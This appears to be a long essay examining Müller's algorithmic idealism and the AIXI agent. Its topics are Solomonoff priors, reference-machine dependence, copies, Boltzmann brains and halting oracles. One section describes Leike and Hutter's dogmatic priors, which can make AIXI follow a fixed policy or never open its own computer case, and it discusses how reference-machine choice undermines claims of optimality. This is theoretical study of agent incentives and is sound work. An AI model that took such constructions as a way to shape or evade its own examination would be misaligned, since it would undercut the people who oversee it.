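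Müller's theorem does not prove his claim that observers will see a simple, lawful world "with high probability". Using the earlier figure of 18,111 bits for our physics and one observer's place in it, the guaranteed probability is about 1 in $10^{5{,}452}$. For an endless run of zeros, with a program of 10 bits, it is about 1 in 1,000. The guarantees for all computable processes need not sum to 1, and Müller says he doesn't know whether convergence to some computable process is certain. He does prove that simple regularities tend to last. If a computable test has given the same answer at every step so far, and can always give it again, the chance of a different answer at the next step tends to zero.

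The argument is much stronger for an observer who already has a rich record. If physics explains the record and no other explanation comes close in weight, physics dominates the mixture, so the next bits will probably follow physics. The argument doesn't explain why there should be an observer with such a record instead of one with a run of zeros.

The theorem also assumes that observers never forget anything, which Müller regards as a defect of the bit model. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) says that the result does not prove that our physical world comes from a computable process, and that it is premature to claim the theory derives the complete world we observe.

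### Other people

Müller uses a second theorem to address the concern that an observer-first theory seems to leave each observer alone. The theorem is about an observer, Alice, who sees another observer, Bob, in her emergent world. Her world gives probabilities for what Bob's brain will record next, while Bob's own state gives the probabilities for what he will experience next. If Bob never forgets and lives forever, the two sets of probabilities converge as his record grows. For example, if Alice's world makes it nearly certain that she will see Bob watch tomorrow's sunrise, then Bob is nearly certain to see it.

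Bob's experience may depart from what Alice sees happen to him if his state is much simpler than the laws of her world plus his location in it, because his record then contains too little information to single out her world. Müller first called the figure that remains in Alice's world a "probabilistic zombie". He now prefers "changeling", because that figure is as conscious as Bob was. He offers the threshold for this divergence as a reasonable conjecture and has not proved it.

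### Two readings of one program

The program that simulates our physics and extracts one observer's percepts has both a physical and an idealist reading. On the physical reading, the stars and nerves it computes exist, and the percepts come from them. On the idealist reading, only the percepts exist, and the stars and nerves are intermediate steps in calculating their probabilities. The code and output are the same on both readings.

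The two readings therefore share one posterior weight. Unlike P and R, they have the same length, so the prior gives neither more weight. Separate probabilities for the two readings have to come from outside the prior. Someone who starts 70% confident in the physical reading will still be 70% confident after any number of percepts.

A weight of 99% on this program therefore means that AIXI expects percepts to continue as they would if matter existed, which is not the same as being 99% sure that matter exists. The difference doesn't affect what AIXI does, because its rewards are part of its percepts. It could matter to an agent that cared about a friend it would never hear from again, because whether the friend exists may depend on whether there is a physical world behind the percepts.

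### The cost of experience without physics

An idealist might instead want a program that describes only the order of appearances, without any physics. It would contain rules such as "a cup looks narrower when the view of the room tilts" or "the cup is still there after a moment of darkness". Suppose each rule takes 100 bits.

| Record of experience | Rules needed | Program without physics | Physics and read-out rule | Shorter program |
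|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank screen | 1 | 100 bits | 18,111 bits | without physics, by 18,011 bits |
| One quiet room | 100 | 10,000 bits | 18,111 bits | without physics, by 8,111 bits |
| Many years of ordinary life | 10,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 18,111 bits | physics, by 981,889 bits |

The physics program gets more prior weight than the list of appearances once the list needs 182 rules. The same few laws of optics determine a cup's outline from every side, its shadow and its reflection in a spoon, while the list needs a separate rule for each. When the observer first looks through a telescope, the list also needs new rules for what appears there, which the physics program already covers without new code.

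Leaving rules out doesn't help for long. If a missing rule costs the program 5 bits of weight each time the regularity appears, then after 20 appearances the program has lost as much as the rule would have added to its length. (Both programs also lose weight on events that neither can predict, and these losses roughly cancel.)

A better rival would be a short program that learns regularities from past experiences. It would still lose weight on each regularity before learning it, unless it discovered the physics behind them, in which case it would be computing a physical world.

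The limiting case is AIXI's own mixture $\xi$, which is lower semicomputable and therefore one of the hypotheses in AIXI's class. As a hypothesis, it means that percepts follow the universal prior directly, which is the closest that the class comes to Müller's law. (His normalised version is not in the class, because normalisation makes the mixture no longer lower semicomputable.) Its posterior weight is

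$$w_t(\xi)\;=\;\frac{2^{-K(\xi)}\,\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}\;=\;2^{-K(\xi)}$$

which never changes. If the mixture takes 50 bits to specify, it starts 18,061 bits ahead of physics. By the time physics has nearly all the weight, the mixture is 50 bits behind, and it stays there. AIXI thus always gives this hypothesis a weight of about $10^{-15}$, whatever it sees. Removing the hypothesis and rescaling the others would leave every prediction the same, since its predictions are already those of the whole mixture.

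### Copies and simulations

Algorithmic idealism makes distinctive predictions about cases where physics describes every body involved but does not specify what an observer should expect to experience. AIXI would make largely the same predictions, because it uses the same mixture. A physicalist disputes whether these predictions are true, or whether there is any fact for them to describe.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 copies of Alice and each wakes up somewhere different. Many people would say Alice is equally likely to wake up as any of them. Müller instead gives higher probability to futures that are easier to describe given her present state, regardless of the number of copies. He applies this to Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, with false memories, in a sufficiently large and long-lived universe. If $10^{90}$ of them share your present state and only one ordinary brain does, you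 should still expect an ordinary day on Müller's account, whereas you would expect chaos if you gave each brain an equal chance.

His argument compares three read-out rules. A rule that picks out chance fluctuations regardless of their contents has almost no probability of producing your exact memories. A rule that searches for a fluctuation with those memories has to contain them, which makes it enormously long. A rule that follows one person on a planet avoids both problems.

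Müller distinguishes closed simulations, which run without outside input, from open ones, which receive it. A closed simulation's program has the same weight whether or not anybody runs it. He concludes that starting the simulation doesn't create its inhabitants and that switching it off doesn't end their experience. He considers a closed simulation of suffering ethically unproblematic because it only displays what would happen anyway. If programmers keep intervening in a simulation, the shortest explanation of the inhabitants' experience eventually includes the programmers' world, and mistreating the inhabitants causes real suffering.

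*Algorithmic Idealism* adds the case of Charlie, who lives in a closed simulation until someone places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. The rabbit has almost no chance of appearing given her state just before, so she will probably experience a day without it, and the startled Charlie on the screen is a changeling. By the same reasoning, the dying patient may wake up in a simple simulated world but probably not in a complicated paradise tailored to their needs.

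### The end of the body

In another of Müller's examples, a meteorite has a 99% chance of hitting Bob and a 1% chance of missing him. The law governing Bob's experiences always supplies a next state, so the branch in which he has no next state is irrelevant to him. If his world still largely determines what he is likely to experience next, he will see the meteorite miss.

Whether it does depends on the other read-out rules. Suppose the shortest rule that would continue with some other body's percepts is 4 bits longer than the ordinary one. Before the impact, the ordinary rule is 16 times as likely, but only 1% of its probability continues. The odds are then about 6 to 1 that Bob finds himself elsewhere. If the other rule is 30 bits longer, the odds are about 10 million to 1 that he sees the miss.

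This immortality comes from the normalisation, which also brought back the anvil problem for AIXI, so it is closer to an assumption than a discovery. Müller himself thinks that Bob's survival with his memories intact is probably an artefact of a model without forgetting. He speculates that a meteorite would erase most of Bob's memory, after which Bob's journey through possible states would start again.

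### Whether anyone could test these predictions

Müller accepts that nobody can check the distinctive predictions from outside. A simulated patient will say that they remember the hospital and have just woken up, whatever the truth about the original patient's experience. He proposes testing the theory first on observations that everyone can share. It could fail, for instance, by predicting large fluctuations in the laws of nature, or by ruling out the correlations between distant measurements that quantum theory predicts. In *Law without law*, he derives such correlations, but only under assumptions about forgetting that no finished version of the theory yet supports.

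Passing such tests would show that the theory is consistent with physics, but wouldn't favour it over the hypothesis of a physical world with the same laws. Müller relies on private experiments, such as being copied or dying, to do that.

The results of private experiments can't be pooled. Suppose that one of Alice's 1,000 copies wakes in a simple world and the others wake in complicated ones. Algorithmic idealism gives Alice a 90% chance of waking in the simple world, whereas treating each copy as equally likely gives her a 0.1% chance. The copy in the simple world therefore has evidence that favours algorithmic idealism by a factor of 900, while each of the other 999 has evidence against it by a factor of about 10. All 1,000 copies exist whichever theory is right, so an outsider who interviews them learns nothing about which one is. Müller replies that Alice was very unlikely to become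 one of the 999, but this persuades only someone who already accepts the probabilities he assigns.

### What the chances are chances of

The philosopher Kelvin McQueen, a realist about the external world, presses this point in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026), where he and Müller disagree over what moves from one state to the next. If what moves is a self that exists in addition to the states, then when a surgeon divides a brain between two bodies, the self goes to one body and leaves the other without one, and nobody can tell which. If a self is only a bundle of connected states, something has to connect them. Physical continuity usually does this, but Müller's states are not in space or time. Every possible continuation of a state exists as a string, so the strings alone don't determine which of them belong to one person.

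Müller answers that the theory needs no selves. He holds that all the copies are equally conscious, and he takes "what will happen to me next?" as a basic question rather than trying to reduce it to anything else. He compares this to quantum theory, which physicists use successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean. The comparison is limited, because physicists can repeat a quantum experiment and publish the frequencies, so the probabilities have a use that everyone can check. The chances in a copying experiment have no such use, so McQueen's question seems more pressing for Müller than for quantum physicists.

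McQueen also challenges the treatment of Boltzmann brains. If an insect's state can contain signs of the table's edge that the insect hasn't noticed, a Boltzmann brain's state might contain signs of the chaos around it, so the natural prediction would be chaos. Müller replies that nearly all such brains are uncorrelated with their surroundings, so their states contain no such signs, and that the shortest description of the chaotic bits to come is a list of them.

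That makes any one chaotic future unlikely, but there are a great many of them, and their probabilities add up. Müller's fuller criterion handles this better because it requires a single short program under which both the past record and its continuation are typical. A program that produces an orderly life followed by chaos has to specify when the order ends, so it has the same disadvantage as any law with a late exception.

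A more common objection is that the brain determines experience, which leaves nothing for the universal prior to explain. In *Algorithmic Idealism*, Müller replies that two explanations can both be correct. For example, the Great Wall of China exists because people wanted protection from raiders, and also because atoms have followed the laws of physics since the early universe. He agrees that the brain accounts for everything we experience in ordinary life, and offers the prior as a deeper reason why it does. A physicalist can accept every prediction about ordinary life and still treat the brain as basic and the prior as a good way to make predictions about it.

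## How the reference machine and the limits of computability affect the ranking

All the program lengths in these comparisons, from the 40 bits for a splice rule to the 18,111 bits for our physics and one observer, depend on the choice of reference machine. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), Wei Dai asked whether complexity is objective if its definition doesn't specify the machine. One commenter thought that every language has a bias. English makes minds and agents easy to describe, Turing machines favour grids of cells that change in discrete steps, and some other language would favour continuous mathematics. A prior based on something like English would therefore favour hypotheses that include souls.

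### How much a change of machine can do

The invariance theorem limits the effect of changing machines. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$K_V(\nu)\;\le\;K_U(\nu)+c$$

for every environment $\nu$. The constant is the length of an interpreter, a program that lets $V$ run programs written for $U$. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, the theorem goes back to a report that Solomonoff published in 1960, and Andrei Kolmogorov began lecturing on description length in Moscow at about the same time.

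If two reference machines can each interpret the other with 100 bits of code, switching between them changes the length of any hypothesis by at most 100 bits, and its lead over another by at most 200. The lead of physics over a list of appearances grows as the observer's record gets longer, so it eventually exceeds any such constant. But neither the length of a splice rule nor the gap of a few dozen bits between a program that simulators manipulate and one that they don't grows this way, so a modest change of machine can reverse leads of that size.

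Even this guarantee depends on how we define the weights. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (2025) weights each hypothesis by the chance that random code produces it, rather than by the length of its shortest program. These weights seem more natural in some ways, but no constant limits how much they can change between machines.

### A machine on which the soul takes one bit

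The theorem gives a constant for each pair of machines, but it doesn't limit how large that constant can be. Take environment P, which splices the agent's actions into a physical world and has 600 bits on an ordinary machine $U$. Its rival R, whose physics computes those actions, has 560. We can build a machine $U'$ with two rules:

- If the program is the single digit 1, run P.
- If the program starts with 0, run the rest of it on $U$.

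$U'$ is universal because it can run any program that $U$ can run, using one extra bit. On $U'$, P takes 1 bit and R takes 561, so odds of $2^{40}$ to 1 in favour of R become $2^{560}$ to 1 in favour of P. The same construction could favour R, or any other hypothesis that $U$ can run.

The table shows how much evidence R needs to draw level on $U'$.

| What AIXI observes | Evidence for R each time | Times needed |
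|---|---|---|
| A bit that R predicts with certainty and P treats as a coin toss | 1 bit | 560 |
| A movement with a probability of 99% under R and 1% under P | 6.6 bits | 85 |
| An event with a probability of 100% under R and 99% under P | 0.0145 bits | about 38,600 |
| Anything to which both give the same probability | none | no number is enough |

A rigged machine does little harm to prediction. If the true rule takes $K$ bits to write on $U$, rigging the machine raises the limit on wrong guesses only from $K$ to $K+1$. But if P and R agree on every percept, their odds never change, so the choice of machine determines which of them AIXI gives more weight.

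We might rule out $U'$ as unnatural, since an interpreter for it on $U$ has to contain all of P. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* considers requiring short interpreters in both directions, but we would still have to choose a machine on which to measure their length. In 2010, Markus Müller, who later developed algorithmic idealism, tried to avoid that choice. He let universal machines simulate one another at random, with short interpreters more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but found that none exists.

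### An agent that never opens its own case

When AIXI has to act, a bad machine can do more damage. Leike and Hutter prove that a dogmatic prior exists for any computable policy $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, so that AIXI follows $\pi$ for as long as $\pi$'s expected average reward stays above $\varepsilon$. (Rewards run from 0 to 1.)

The proof uses an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture $\xi$ until the agent departs from $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever after that. The new prior mixes the two:

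$$\xi' \;=\; \tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same percepts, so the posterior weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. The value of departing from $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than the value of following it. AIXI therefore keeps following $\pi$ and never learns whether departing from it would actually be punished.

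The construction also works with a single forbidden action, which can be a test of what the agent is. Christiano's Model 1, in which the agent's outputs come from outside physics, can lead by 4,700 bits if the agent has only a local model and has not seen inside its own computer. Suppose AIXI can open the computer's case, and $\nu$ ends all rewards if it does. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\nu$ has 91% of the weight. With 100 steps left and a reward of 0.5 per step, AIXI expects a total reward of 50 if it leaves the case closed and at most 9.1 if it opens it. So AIXI leaves the case closed, and Model 1 keeps its lead.

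Installing this dogma lowers the weight of every other hypothesis by only a factor of 20, or a little over 4 bits. On an ordinary machine the dogma would be harmless. If the mixture takes 50 bits to specify and the rule about the case takes another 100, $\nu$ has a weight of about $2^{-150}$, which stays the same while the case is closed.

The dogma also blocks only the evidence that AIXI would have to gather by its own actions. Under $\nu$, the percepts follow the usual mixture until AIXI opens the case, so AIXI still learns normally from what it sees if an engineer opens it. A dogma need not favour dualism. For example, an environment that penalises AIXI for touching the anvil would protect its hardware without AIXI needing any belief about what the hardware does.

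Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps. Each program on their machine begins with $m$ arbitrary bits, and the machine reverses the agent's action at every step where the corresponding bit is 1. All patterns of reversals have equal weight, so each action is as likely to be reversed as not, and every policy looks equally good. Actions are therefore irrelevant to the whole mixture, even though many of its programs respond to them, whereas Christiano's Model 2 makes them irrelevant only within one hypothesis. The machine is very unnatural, since it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer.

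### What is left of AIXI's optimality

These results undermine the claim that AIXI is optimal because it collects the most reward on average across computable worlds. That average, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 as a measure of intelligence, weights each world by the length of its program on a chosen machine. AIXI gets the top score if its prior uses the same machine. If AIXI has a suitable dogmatic prior and we score it on an ordinary machine, its score can be as close as we like to the lowest possible. There is also a machine on which doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

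Another defence was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that this is true of every policy. Where two policies first choose different actions, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after one action and 0 forever after the other. Even an agent that destroys its own processor is therefore Pareto optimal. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the reference machine.

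AIXI's predictions about its own policy still converge, and later punishment can't deter an agent that cares only about the next reward. Exploration also helps. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a variant of AIXI that sometimes acts just to gain information, approaches the best possible value on average over time, whichever reference machine it uses. But it has to take actions that it expects to be very dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward, and it can meet this standard by entering a trap, since no policy could do better from there. This seems a poor remedy for an agent that is uncertain what an anvil would do to it.

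### Whether different machines lead to the same beliefs

The usual answer to the charge of arbitrariness, which Neth calls the convergence reply, is that data make the choice of machine unimportant. By the invariance theorem, each universal prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other universal prior gives it. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that the predictions of any two universal priors almost surely converge. The "almost surely" matters a little, because for any two such priors there are some sequences on which they never agree.

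This reply is weaker for beliefs about the agent's nature than for predictions. An AIXI that uses $U$ and another that uses $U'$ come to expect the same percepts when given the same history. But if P and R agree on those percepts, one AIXI still favours R by $2^{40}$ to 1 and the other favours P by $2^{560}$ to 1.

A different objection is that nobody can compute a universal prior. The usual answer is that we can approximate one, for example by limiting how long we search for short programs. Neth argues that we can't combine this answer with the answer to the previous objection. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. We can build this sequence by computing, at each step, which bit the prior makes more probable and writing down the other. The prior never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so the probability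 of the whole sequence shrinks to zero.

Two approximations can rule out different possibilities, and then they aren't guaranteed to converge. In Neth's simplest example, one prior treats every bit as a fair coin toss and the other is certain that every bit will be zero. After a million zeros, the first still gives the next zero a probability of one half. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which implies that if one prior gives positive probability to something the other rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same data.

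An approximation of AIXI with a strict time limit might leave out a program that simulates its own computer, while one with a longer limit might include it. If an approximation never considers the program, no evidence can give it weight.

We could accept only approximations that share the same blind spots, but Neth points out that this would exclude some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's method was supposed to avoid. Someone might also say that their real prior is the uncomputable one and the approximation is just a tool for calculating it, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior in any meaningful sense.

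Neth's argument shows that convergence can fail, but it doesn't show that sensible approximations often diverge. A theorem in Sterkenburg's more recent work on the same conflict, *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), suggests a partial remedy. Sterkenburg separates reliability (finding the truth if the world is computable) from optimality (predicting about as well as any available method in any world). If a mixture gives a method the weight $w$, the mixture's total log loss (the bits of surprise in the data) exceeds that method's by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ on every sequence. We can therefore average two rival approximations with equal weights, and the result is computable and never falls more than one bit behind either. But the average also has a blind spot, so no approximation contains all the others. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's approach does not escape this conflict either, because a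 generalised form of Putnam's argument applies to it.

### Souls that no program can match

AIXI's prior also leaves out anything that no program can do. For example, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt, so a soul that could do this would have no weight in the prior.

This applies only to souls that AIXI observes. P is compatible with a chooser of any power, because environments don't have to predict AIXI's own choices. Under the joint prior, an uncomputable chooser has no weight either.

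In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagined aliens who sell black boxes that answer one halting question per hour. Scientists test a sample in every way they can and find no fault. The AI that protects Earth from fraud uses a universal prior, so it gives such boxes zero probability and attributes the correct answers to chance. Dai thought a person would eventually believe the aliens, and that this shows the prior doesn't capture what we mean by induction. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) adds that an agent with this prior could never realise the prior was wrong.

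A more powerful reference machine doesn't solve the problem. If the prior includes programs that can consult a halting oracle, it still leaves out devices that solve the halting problem for those programs. The oracle-based classes that Meulemans and colleagues use also leave out some possibilities, since no countable class of hypotheses contains every possible sequence. Dai's earlier proposal to measure complexity by the length of a description in set theory leaves out a device that decides every statement of set theory.

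One commenter on Dai's 2012 list thought zero might be the right probability for the most powerful devices, because a device that answered every question about the universe would have to answer whether it was about to answer "no", and either answer would be wrong. Dai replied that his device only decides statements in a particular logic, which need not be able to describe it.

### What AIXI would believe about a real oracle

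AIXI would not have to treat the box's answers as luck, because its class contains computable imitations of the box. Suppose every question concerns a program of at most 100 bits. Among those that eventually halt, let $q$ be one that runs the longest. To find out whether another of these programs halts, we can run it for as long as $q$ runs. If it hasn't halted by then, it never will. A program that contains $q$ and this procedure answers all of the roughly $10^{30}$ possible questions correctly. It needs about 100 bits for $q$ and perhaps 70 more for the rest. Nobody can work out which program is $q$, but AIXI doesn't have to, because its class contains every candidate and it discards those that give wrong answers.

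Running $q$ may take longer than the age of the universe. This doesn't lower the imitation's weight, but it is a problem for a materialist explanation of the box, because no ordinary machine could finish the calculation in an hour. A hypothesis of ordinary physics can therefore do no better than a coin toss on the hardest questions, and it loses one bit of weight on each. After about 170 of them, or a week at the aliens' rate, the imitation has equal weight. AIXI would then come to believe in ordinary physics plus the result of an immense calculation that nothing in the room carries out. Such a calculation amounts to a computable soul, so restricting AIXI to computable hypotheses doesn't protect materialism from evidence of this kind.

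AIXI needs a $q$ only about one bit longer for each extra bit of question length. It never believes that the box is right about all programs, though it can be nearly certain of the next answer.

Some uncomputable feats leave no such pattern. In an example from *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, the aliens sell a sheet of paper with a thousand binary digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a random program halts. No program much shorter than the digits can produce them. However many digits people verify, AIXI still gives the next one a 50% chance of being correct. A soul that recited omega would look to AIXI like someone tossing a coin. If a second soul recited the same digits afterwards, AIXI would soon learn that it repeats the first.

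In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009), Yudkowsky defends the universal prior by arguing that it only has to match computable reasoners. A person who believes in the oracle still makes predictions by some computable method, and AIXI's class contains that method. The bound on log loss therefore limits the believer's advantage over AIXI, even in an uncomputable world.

Dai answered that the bound doesn't cover every way of scoring predictions. Someone with an oracle could build a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the universal predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor's guesses would then always be wrong, while a program that always guesses 0 would be right infinitely often. Yudkowsky replied that the predictor's probabilities would approach one half, so its log loss would stay close to that of assigning one half to every bit.

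Dai then constructed a bet that needs no adversary. At each step, the agent bets on the next bit of a sequence of 1s, with a 0 only after each of a series of busy beaver numbers. Betting on 1 always pays $2^{-100}$, and betting on 0 pays 1 if a 0 comes. A person who knows how rare 0s are will always bet on 1. The universal predictor gives a 0 a chance above $2^{-100}$ at any step with a short enough description, so it keeps betting on 0 at those steps and losing. The total loss grows without limit, but in steps so small that no agent with an ordinary lifetime would notice it.
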